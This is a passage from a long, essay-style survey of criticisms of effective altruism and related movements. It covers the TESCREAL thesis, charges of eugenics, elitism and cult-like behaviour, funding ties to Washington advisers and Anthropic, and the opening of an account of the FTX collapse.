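Even if the whole TESCREAL genealogy is correct, it doesn't show what anyone in it believes today. By the same reasoning, according to the blog post, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too.

Gebru and Torres reply that the old attitudes survived along with the ideas. They cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press might call them neo-Nazis. They also cite support for Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and IQ. One piece of evidence concerns effective altruism directly. Carla Cremer, a former member, described an internal metric that took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120.

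Rating people by IQ is crude and snobbish. But eugenics is about who should be born, and an organisation can be obsessed with IQ without having any view on that. The evidence shows that some prominent people held racist views and that a fixation on intelligence is common in these circles. It doesn't show how many effective altruists hold those views or share that fixation. A survey of members on race, disability and genetic selection would be much more informative than more quotations from the 1990s.

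Part of the dispute is over what "eugenics" means. A reader commenting on *Against TESCREALISM* asks what is wrong with "positive, voluntaryist eugenics", and many transhumanists would presumably ask the same. If the word covers parents who freely choose among embryos, then some members of the bundle openly support eugenics. But most people are horrified by eugenics because of forced sterilisation, and someone's support for embryo selection is not evidence that they would support forced sterilisation.

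### Transhumanists on the left

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, answered Gebru and Torres in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Both are futurists who don't recognise themselves in the thesis's description of libertarian billionaires. They argued that the thesis is itself a left-wing conspiracy theory and that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Two years later they repeated their case on the Bungacast podcast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which contrasted "bourgeois futurism" with an alternative kind.

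Hughes had described such an alternative in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. He wanted democratic governments to make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone, instead of banning them or leaving them to the market. Others on the left have had similar thoughts. *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?* (Steinhoff and Kjøsen, 2021) introduced a journal issue on whether Marxism and transhumanism can be combined. H. G. Wells, whom Gebru and Torres cite as a utopian of the first wave, was a socialist.

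If socialists can hold the belief at the core of the bundle, then that belief can't by itself explain why a few private companies are racing to build AGI. Who owns the technology must matter a great deal. Torres could fairly reply that the paper is about the transhumanists who have money and influence, and that Marxist transhumanists have not received comparable funding.

### Friends, grants and agreement

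The social and financial links are easier to check than the intellectual ancestry, and many are close. Peter Thiel gave over $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. DeepMind's founders secured Thiel's investment after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn also backed the company early. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) adds that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

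Effective altruists and people worried about existential risk were also mixing early on. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes a LessWrong comment by MacAskill from November 2012, a year after the movement got its name. He wrote that saving a life in a poor country is still good, but that for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk matters far more than poverty relief. This counts against the blog post's account of a movement that simply grew out of Singer's ideas.

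Other links are very weak. Globaia's list of where the money went includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI and is a critic of effective altruists. Similar chains could link almost anyone in AI to almost anyone else.

Citing someone does not make you a follower. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about the danger of "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech (2023) reports that Gebru responded by tweeting that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. But Bengio may have agreed with Bostrom on only one point.

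Gebru and Torres studied leaders and funders, who go to the same events and take the same donors' money. Ordinary members may have much less in common. *Against TESCREALISM* reports that its author doesn't know what roughly half of the seven ideologies are, and that most effective altruists the author knows don't either. Researchers could measure the overlap by asking a sample of effective altruists what they think of the other six ideologies, and AI developers what they think of all seven. A high rate of agreement would be strong evidence for the thesis.

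### Paradise, doom and the quarrel over speed

Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die, and he wants governments to stop the research. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths, because it could save the sick and the hungry. Gebru and Torres place both men in the TESCREAL bundle because, they argue, its members share the belief that AGI will bring paradise if it goes well and doom if it doesn't.

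Brennan, a rationalist writer, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some basic assumptions. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who a medieval peasant visiting America would notice agree about elections, free speech and equality before the law. Outsiders who don't know about the shared assumptions will struggle to follow the argument between Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

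But Brennan distinguishes the premises behind a conversation from what each person in it believes. Effective altruists often accept the case for worrying about AI but reject transhumanism, and some reject the paradise too. *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of Brian Tomasik, who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both space colonisation and digital minds.

Torres replies that "family disputes can be vicious". In Torres's account, accelerationists think we are ready for superintelligence now and many effective altruists think we aren't ready yet, but both want to build a civilisation across many galaxies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper, repeats Torres's judgment that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

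This is a fair description of some people on each side. It doesn't fit Andreessen very well, because in Brennan's view he expects AI to transform the world about as much as the internet did. It also doesn't fit anyone who wants to stop AGI because it might kill their children. Torres, too, wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Legislators have to decide whether companies should be free to build AGI, and on that question Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

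Torres goes further and calls the bundle a secular religion, one that promises immortality, a heaven among the stars, and even resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen soon enough. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, sees the same parallels. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces Torres's own language to theological debates of the early twentieth century. Like Torres, it argues from the ancestry of ideas. The parallels may help explain why people find these ideas attractive, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

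### What are Torres and the longtermists arguing about?

Brennan gives two inconsistent accounts of what the dispute is about. On climate change, Brennan says the disagreement is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, which Brennan thinks would justify considering a temporary ban on aeroplanes if longtermists didn't believe that other threats were worse. Whether someone works on AI or the climate then depends on whether they expect AI to kill us within 30 years. By the end of the essay, however, Brennan says the dispute is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like".

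The second answer rests on Torres's earlier writing, which calls for slowing or halting technological innovation, and for humility, lower birth rates and closeness to nature. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% now, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need ventilators. This is a good objection to a literal halt, but it doesn't defend AGI, since a person can want ventilators without wanting to settle other galaxies. If Brennan is right about Torres, though, at least one of longtermism's fiercest critics dislikes its picture of a good future, and better behavior by its supporters would not change that.

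Brennan also thinks Torres makes ordinary activities look like a plot. Torres complains that members of these movements raise funds, work with governments and advise people on how to talk to journalists, which every social movement does. Torres also criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without threatening force. This is a fair question, and a difficult one for anyone who wants AI development to stop.

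The essay barely discusses eugenics, though, and mostly responds to Torres's popular articles, so a reader persuaded by the historical part of the paper would still be persuaded.

### Ideology or profit?

Gebru and Torres claim that these ideologies drive the race to AGI even though many people in the race don't hold them. Showing that most AI engineers have never heard of cosmism therefore wouldn't refute them. Their claim depends on why founders and early funders acted, and on that point they have a real case. Sam Altman said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a 2007 book that Goertzel co-edited, when general intelligence was an unpopular subject.

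But the ambition to build general AI is older than the TESCREAL bundle. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field of AI aimed at machines that could perform "the most advanced human thought activities", more than thirty years before anyone founded the Extropy Institute. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis ignores the many strands of AI's history that don't fit it. The best reply to this objection is the narrower and plausible claim that researchers backed away from the goal after early promises failed, and that it took true believers to revive it.

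Writers can also influence people without persuading them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity was good and that people should help make it happen, but he now wants to shut the research down. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that doom was the default outcome of a badly designed AGI. It influenced Musk, who helped to found OpenAI the next year. People who set out to warn the world about AGI may have done as much to start the race as people who promised paradise. AI safety researchers can take this uncomfortable possibility seriously without believing anything about eugenics.

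Since 2022, money has been the simpler explanation than ideology for the pursuit of AGI. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023. Investors can want a share of that business without believing in a theory of posthumanity. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* examines who benefits from talk of AGI, and argues that such talk makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Gebru and Torres themselves make a similar point when they say that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability.

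One way to separate ideology from profit as a motive for building general-purpose AI is to look at developers outside the TESCREAL movements. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, also builds general-purpose models. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek started after OpenAI had shown what was possible. The ideologies probably explain much of why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist, but much less of why investors now give them so much money.

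### Can anyone test a system that is meant to do everything?

The paper's engineering argument doesn't depend on its historical claims. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles, but nobody can appropriately test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety. For example, the designers of a program that detects a crop disease can specify the crop and an acceptable error rate, then test the program in the conditions where farmers will use it. Nobody can specify those conditions for a system meant to handle any request.

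Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because people had used it to generate authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. The episode fits the argument, but it could also show that Meta hadn't tested the model enough, since the public found serious faults so quickly.

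Some people who work on AI safety agree with much of this. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recalls an engineering firm where everyone knew exactly what each part was supposed to do, and asks what an AGI that runs a company as Jeff Bezos does would be supposed to do at any given time. Nobody knows, and the reason to build such an AGI is that it could work this out itself. In *Science*, Bengio, whom Gebru had assigned to the TESCREAL bundle, joined Cohen and Kolt in urging governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test.

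The usual response is to ask for less than a complete test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concentrates on severe harms, on the grounds that developers can't wait to see those happen before deciding how to prevent them. It proposes that developers make a "safety case", a structured argument from several kinds of evidence that a system won't cause such harm. They might show that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, or that monitoring would catch it if it tried. We also license doctors without testing them on every patient they will meet, but we have centuries of experience of how doctors behave after passing their exams, and very little of how advanced AI behaves after passing a test.

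If models that passed such tests kept causing serious harm in use, Gebru and Torres would be right in practice as well as in principle. A long record of tests that predicted behaviour well would count against them. They are right that nobody can certify a general system as safe for every use, but their recommendation that researchers build only well-scoped tools also needs an argument that the benefits of general systems aren't worth the risk.

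"The TESCREAL Bundle" gives a partial account of how narrow AI tools lose investment to big models. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. Yet the big models performed poorly in those languages.

### From a paper to a label

Torres introduced the idea to a general audience before the paper came out, in a Truthdig series on eugenics that ended with *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Articles in Scientific American and the Financial Times endorsed the concept. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* used it to explain both doomers and accelerationists, and Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) relied on Torres for its account of what technology leaders believe.

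Academics have also taken up the TESCREAL thesis. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the TESCREAL paper. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts the genealogy and argues that the humanity these ideologies promise to liberate doesn't include Black and marginalised people. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, an entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, now also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, which improves the history but makes eugenics less central to it.

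Lazar thinks the thesis has received little serious engagement, and blames Gebru and Torres for attacking anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres answers that the term is still fairly new and that its use is growing. Torres also defends being polemical, arguing that there is good reason to be upset about a powerful movement that is dangerous and often racist.

As the label spread, some writers applied it too loosely. *Against TESCREALISM* criticizes a Washington Spectator article that connected these ideologies with Silicon Valley's rightward turn and with "Putin's agenda". The post says that 72% of effective altruists are on the left or centre left. Gebru and Torres aren't responsible for every use of their acronym, but a label that covers seven ideologies makes this kind of mistake easy. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines effective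 altruism separately, as impartial calculation joined to a narrow, quantitative view of reason. Effective altruists may dislike that description, but it is specific enough for them to dispute.

### The charge that effective altruism is a cult

Torres's language has grown harsher. In December 2025 Torres published "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why". *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) renewed the attack in September, when Anthropic seemed about to sell shares to the public. Torres fears that the sale will bring billions of dollars to effective altruism, because Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the very first effective altruists.

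Much of the September article is about Bankman-Fried, expensive property and leaders who lived less modestly than they claimed. If true, these are reasons to distrust the leaders, but they don't make the movement a cult, which would have to control its members' lives, demand obedience and punish people for leaving. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* comes closer to describing one, by pointing to group houses, the overthrow of ordinary morality and the vision of a corrupt world about to fall. Some small fringe groups were worse. *Against TESCREALISM* accepts that Leverage Research, a group of about 20 people linked to the rationalists, was "culty", but compares blaming all rationalists for it to condemning a college because a small cult once formed there.

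Torres has received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns this and attributes it to the internet at large, since no prominent figure in these movements supports such behaviour. Brennan also describes going to parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. A cult would be unlikely to tolerate so much disagreement about the issue it cares about most.

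Andreessen has used this language too. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate, he blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Truthdig had used the phrase "apocalypse cult" to introduce Torres's account of breaking with longtermism. Torres uses such language to persuade people to reject both effective altruists and accelerationists, while Andreessen uses it to persuade them to stop listening to warnings about AI.

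## The charge of elitism and unaccountable power

Critics object that nobody chose longtermists to decide which risks humanity should take. Someone can make this objection while sharing longtermists' values and seeing no eugenics in them. Some of the most detailed versions come from people who work on existential risk.

### Who speaks for humanity?

Carla Zoe Cremer, who also described the IQ metric, and Luke Kemp worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) called the study of human extinction vital but objected to how most of the field did it. It named the field's dominant method the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. The disaster this approach aims to avoid is the loss of an enormously valuable high-tech future.

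Cremer and Kemp pointed out that, on Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years but made no major technological progress. A nuclear war that soon killed everyone would also be one, though most people would surely think the war far worse.

Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular view may be right, but argued that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one rare view set the agenda. It is unclear how rare the view is. They cited a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. They had no comparable figure for the public.

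These values affect what people recommend. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of a delay or a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp noticed that the field is often readier to stop dangerous experiments in biology. Its scholars may think a ban would be easier to achieve there. Or, Cremer and Kemp suggested, they may want AI because their picture of the future depends on it. That is a guess about motives, but it matters who decides whatever their motives are, because how much danger is worth accepting to get advanced AI depends on how much you want what it might bring, and the people who would bear the danger want different things.

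Critics also feared what governments might do in the name of survival. Bostrom had described a way to protect civilisation from very dangerous inventions: everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" could send in drones or the police. He published this in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, though it can be read as a thought experiment.

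Cremer and Kemp argued that scholars of existential risk were seeking influence and getting it, contrary to the objection that they had no power to put their ideas into practice. A report by the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk, Boris Johnson had cited Ord when he was prime minister, and a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defines an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Cremer and Kemp thought the field plainly fitted this definition.

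They wanted researchers to survey the public, recruit people with other backgrounds and values, and submit policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They based this partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. But everyone in that model agrees on what counts as a better answer, which isn't true of people who disagree about humanity's future.

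Cremer and Kemp's other, better reason is that voters are very unlikely to let anyone sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia, even if the calculations favor it. Voters might also neglect future generations, who have no vote. But Cremer and Kemp pointed to citizens' assemblies on climate change, which have recommended far-reaching measures. This suggests that people given time to learn about a long-term problem take it seriously.

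### The members and the donors

Of the 2,078 people who answered the 2024 EA Survey, 69% were men, 75% were white, and 70% leaned left, while 4.5% leaned right. Their median age was 31. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, and the researchers suspect that less committed members are less likely to answer.

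The white share is not unusual for Britain, since 82% of people in England and Wales are white, but it is much higher than in the world's population, on whose behalf longtermists make their plans. It has fallen from 83% in 2018, while the share of men has hardly changed.

The donors are a far smaller group. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile article, counts six EA-aligned grantmakers that gave $1.25 billion between them in 2025. Coefficient Giving's total of over $1 billion would be about four-fifths of that, and most of its money comes from one married couple. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, it is also the largest single funder of "meta" charities, which raise money for other charities or recruit people to the cause, so even organisations whose job is to find new donors depend on it.

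The critics depended on the same donors. Cremer and Kemp listed more than $14 million in Open Philanthropy funding for Cremer's institute in Oxford, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded Kemp's in Cambridge.

Such dependence can discourage criticism. In early 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, posted *Doing EA Better* anonymously because they feared for their careers. They argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a technical correction, but resists "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic methods. Employers and grantmakers looked for "value-aligned" people. The group thought this meant people who accepted a whole set of views beyond a commitment to doing good, including utilitarianism, longtermism and a technocratic style of philanthropy.

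Their best example was an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Its author, who used a pseudonym, warned about conflicts of interest and about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry did not win a prize, and FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

An anonymous group's fears can't show how often funders punish critics. Prominent funders had said they valued disagreement, and the group believed them. But an applicant who isn't sure how a funder will react has a reason to keep quiet, especially if nobody else funds their kind of work.

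*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a reply on the movement's forum, objects that no movement would give "enthusiastic funding" to critics who call it morally corrupt, as Alice Crary had called effective altruism. That is probably true, but a funder could still protect applicants who question its strategy without paying people who want to abolish the movement.

### Which reforms did the movement adopt?

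Cremer had already asked for structural changes. According to *How democratic is Effective Altruism really*, she wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work, make funding decisions transparent and give members some control over where the money went. *Doing EA Better* made similar demands, arguing that structural problems need structural solutions.

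In 2023 Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism sorted through ideas like these with Ozzie Gooen, of a small research institute, and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. Wise's summary (2023) describes interviews with about 20 people in six countries and a catalogue of nearly everything posted about reform on the EA Forum over the preceding year. *2023 project on reforms in EA* collects the results, which include advice for boards, conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers and a guide to whistleblowing.

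Organisations were free to ignore all of this. A list of further ideas, posted on the EA Forum in November 2023, described most of them as still open to anyone who wanted to carry them out. A commenter on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* doubted that the project was impartial, because its staff overlapped with the existing community health team. Donald also worked for the movement's main funder, whose power critics wanted to reduce.

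Some organisations did change. Robinson, the chief executive of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella organisation for EA projects, published an account of the reforms it made after FTX collapsed. But the reforms that would have moved power from donors to members were not adopted. Nobody broke up Open Philanthropy, and members don't vote on its grants. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* explains that the 2024 survey asked about 1,850 members how the movement should divide its resources, but no funder has to follow their answer.

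A members' vote probably wouldn't satisfy Cremer and Kemp's own objection. The members are mostly young, white, left-leaning men with good degrees, and the public didn't choose them either. Letting them allocate the money might produce better grants and would make the movement more democratic for effective altruists, but it would give little say to people outside the movement, such as a farmer in Bangladesh who has views about the future of humanity.

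### Advisers in Washington

The charge is more serious when donors fund advice to governments. Cremer and Kemp noted that Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

The subject reached a wider audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

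These reports show who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that a fellow changed a bill or that anyone at Open Philanthropy told a fellow what to recommend. Critics inferred that the fellows were steering Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from the harms that AI ethics researchers study. The inference is reasonable, because a funder that cares about catastrophes will tend to support people who already care about them and needn't give any orders. Testing it would require comparing what these offices did with what similar offices without a fellow did.

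Outside money for congressional staff is common. Politico also found that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. Effective altruists didn't invent the practice, but that doesn't make it a good one, and a voter might reasonably want to know about both kinds of funding.

Some critics care more about the advisers' competence than about who pays them. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines an America that responded to drones by ignoring aeronautical engineers and aviation safety experts. In this scenario, funders instead pay vast sums to new graduates and "oddball drone bloggers", who study the danger that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

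The joke is funny, and it makes a good point about whom policymakers listen to. Dull experience with failing products is valuable, and people who have thought about superintelligence for years may have none. But the joke works only if the reader already finds the danger absurd. Aviation experts learned from a century of crashes, and nobody has comparable experience with machines more capable than people. Everyone who advises on such machines is therefore an amateur of some kind, and a sensible government would want to hear from several kinds.

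### Ties to Anthropic

The newest version of the charge concerns Anthropic, which many of its critics regard as an effective altruist company. Williams argued in November 2026 that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to stop them, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which had also published Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians. Evidently, someone can want AI companies restrained and distrust effective altruists for failing to restrain them.

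Many of the personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism are public. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes Daniela Amodei telling Wired that "effective altruism" is a bit of an outdated term, and contrasts this with her marriage to Karnofsky. Amanda Askell, an early employee who used to be married to William MacAskill, said that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

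A marriage is an ordinary reason to declare a conflict of interest, even if Amodei is telling the truth about herself. If a grantmaker's spouse runs a company, people will want to know who decides on grants to the groups that assess the company, whatever either spouse thinks of effective altruism.

The financial ties could soon become much larger. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Anthropic's value in its public share offering at around $1.5 trillion. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 forum post, describes how the proceeds could compromise the movement. Employees of AI companies get rich from their shares and donate to effective altruist groups, some of which oversee or criticise those companies and so come to depend on the companies' success. The post compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator,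 except that this happens through charity and without anyone planning it.

This mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. An organisation that expects a large gift from Anthropic's employees next year may find other companies more interesting to investigate. But each step needs evidence. When Torres predicted a "massive influx" of money to effective altruism, the offering hadn't happened, and how much employees will give, and to whom, is still a guess. A useful test would compare how groups with and without donors from Anthropic judge the company. For now, the movement's willingness to complain is some evidence against capture, since both of these posts appeared on its own forum.

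### The left-wing press in 2026

American left-wing magazines began writing about effective altruism again in the autumn of 2026, after the Defense Department attacked it, though they did not want to side with Donald Trump. In The Nation, *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) ridicules the idea of a conspiracy against AI but calls the movement's excesses far worse than pessimism about the technology. In The New Republic, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the Silicon Valley elite took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

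Effective altruism tells rich people to give their money away, which makes it an odd justification for hoarding wealth. Crary makes a better version of this criticism, arguing that the movement praises people who "earn to give", taking lucrative jobs in order to donate, but never questions the economy that makes them rich. In the 2024 survey, 15% of respondents called earning to give their main career strategy, up from 10% two years earlier. Gyauch-Lewis's claim about motives is harder to support, because some of the richest people in Silicon Valley, including Marc Andreessen, reject effective altruism and seem able to justify their wealth without it.

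Jacob Davis makes the most specific accusation, in Jacobin. He has some respect for bednets and thinks that critics go wrong by taking the movement's principles at face value. He argues that the flow of money shows that effective altruism mostly maintains an insular subculture around the technology industry, with conferences, fellowships and think tanks for its members. One of his examples is Manifund, a fundraising body that recently hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted fraudster who once ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

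Davis counts about $840 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. His total is well below Coefficient Giving's own, so the database he used probably omits some grants. The word "increasingly" is also poorly timed, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's programmes for 2026 is about twice what Davis counts for all long-term risks in 2025.

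Incomplete data have misled effective altruists too. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) initially reported that the movement's grants had declined steadily since 2022 and that AI was displacing global health. Commenters then supplied missing figures, and in one thread they suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might lack half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. With more funders included, total funding no longer seemed to be falling, and GiveWell was maintaining its spending, though not growing as fast as the rest. Jacco withdrew some of the original conclusions.

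Whatever the exact sums, the accusation holds if AI safety research achieves nothing, because the money then only subsidizes the researchers. Davis argues that the problem can't currently be solved and that, given Anthropic's valuation, it is among the least neglected in history. The second claim is mistaken because investment in building AI is not the same as spending on making it safe. Similarly, carmakers' wealth doesn't mean that road safety needs no independent funding.

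His claim that safety research often helps AI companies is stronger. Training a model on human feedback, for example, was meant to make it do what people want, which also makes it easier to sell. Many effective altruists make the same complaint. A donor who wants to avoid subsidising the industry has reason to prefer work that companies wouldn't pay for themselves, such as outside evaluation or research on regulation.

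*EA Safety* (Rao 2026) is harder to place politically. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many rationalist friends, considers rationalists people of integrity but thinks their power now needs checks and balances. He argues that they are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. For example, a forecaster may go from 80% to 60% confidence that a policy will work without asking whether the forecast measures the right thing or who is entitled to set the priorities.

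Cremer and Kemp had a similar worry about numbers that make personal judgments look objective. But Rao's target, which he calls the "EA formation", is hard to pin down because it includes philanthropy, rationalism, AI governance, parts of the AI industry and anyone whose outlook they have shaped. A definition this wide makes the group look more powerful and united than it may be, which was also a problem with TESCREAL.

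### How far do the replies go?

Defenders say that most of the movement's money and members have gone to causes other than AI. The movement did spend more on global health than on AI for most of its history, and 26.5% of respondents to the 2024 survey described giving money as their main way of doing good. These are donors with ordinary jobs and no influence in Washington. This is a good reply to the claim that effective altruism as a whole is a scheme to gain power over AI.

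Pointing to the movement's ordinary donors is a weaker reply to complaints about its leadership. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 post by an insider, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the post, making advanced AI go well is in practice all that matters among the most prominent organisations. If so, ordinary donors improve the movement's reputation but have little say in what its most powerful organisations do.

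Another reply is that philanthropy in a neglected field is always concentrated. If only one large foundation thinks a problem is worth funding, it will dominate the field, and it would be unreasonable to blame it for the others' lack of interest. Similarly, longtermist researchers may be unrepresentative of humanity, but other people are free to choose what they study, and most have chosen other subjects. This reply explains how the concentration arose and shows that the donors did nothing wrong by giving, but it doesn't justify leaving an influential funder accountable to nobody. It also becomes weaker as governments and companies start to fund AI safety work.

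Defenders also point out that many AI safety advocates want democratic governments to regulate AI. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the field hardly considered stopping a dangerous technology, but some of its best-known figures now call for that. A law would need the votes of elected representatives, whereas a few companies now decide on their own how fast to build AI, so these advocates are more democratic than the industry about who should have the final say.

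However, elected representatives rely heavily on the people who explain AI to them, and the same donors fund some of those people. Public money for technical staff in Congress would reduce this problem, as would clear disclosure of who funds each fellow and think tank. The 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk* argues that some of the elites whose interests the field serves are also adding to the risk. A donor who made a fortune from Anthropic shares could sincerely want strict laws for AI companies and still be the wrong person to fund advice on how strict those laws should be.

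## The FTX collapse and the dispute over its causes

Critics had warned that effective altruism depended on too few rich donors. In November 2022 it emerged that one of them, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had been giving away money that belonged to FTX's customers. The fraud gave people unfamiliar with moral philosophy a reason to distrust the movement, and it started a long argument about whether effective altruist ideas had helped to cause it.

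### From earning to give to bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried was studying physics at MIT when William MacAskill met him for lunch in 2012. He was already a utilitarian and wanted to help farm animals. MacAskill suggested earning to give. Bankman-Fried asked some animal charities whether they would rather have his time or his money, and they chose the money. He spent about three years at Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and by his own account gave away about half his pay.

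In late 2017, after working briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the centre. Many of its first employees were effective altruists, and wealthy supporters of the movement lent it much of the money it traded with. In 2019 he and Gary Wang, another effective altruist, opened FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit money and trade cryptocurrency. By January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. Bankman-Fried said he would give away nearly all of his fortune, and the FTX Future Fund soon began making large grants, mostly to longtermist projects.

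FTX and Alameda were in theory separate companies, but FTX let Alameda draw on customers' deposits almost without limit. FTX's software sold off other traders' holdings if their losses grew too large, but it exempted Alameda.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The token's price fell and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, which FTX couldn't return because Alameda had spent so much of the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

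### The conviction and the appeals

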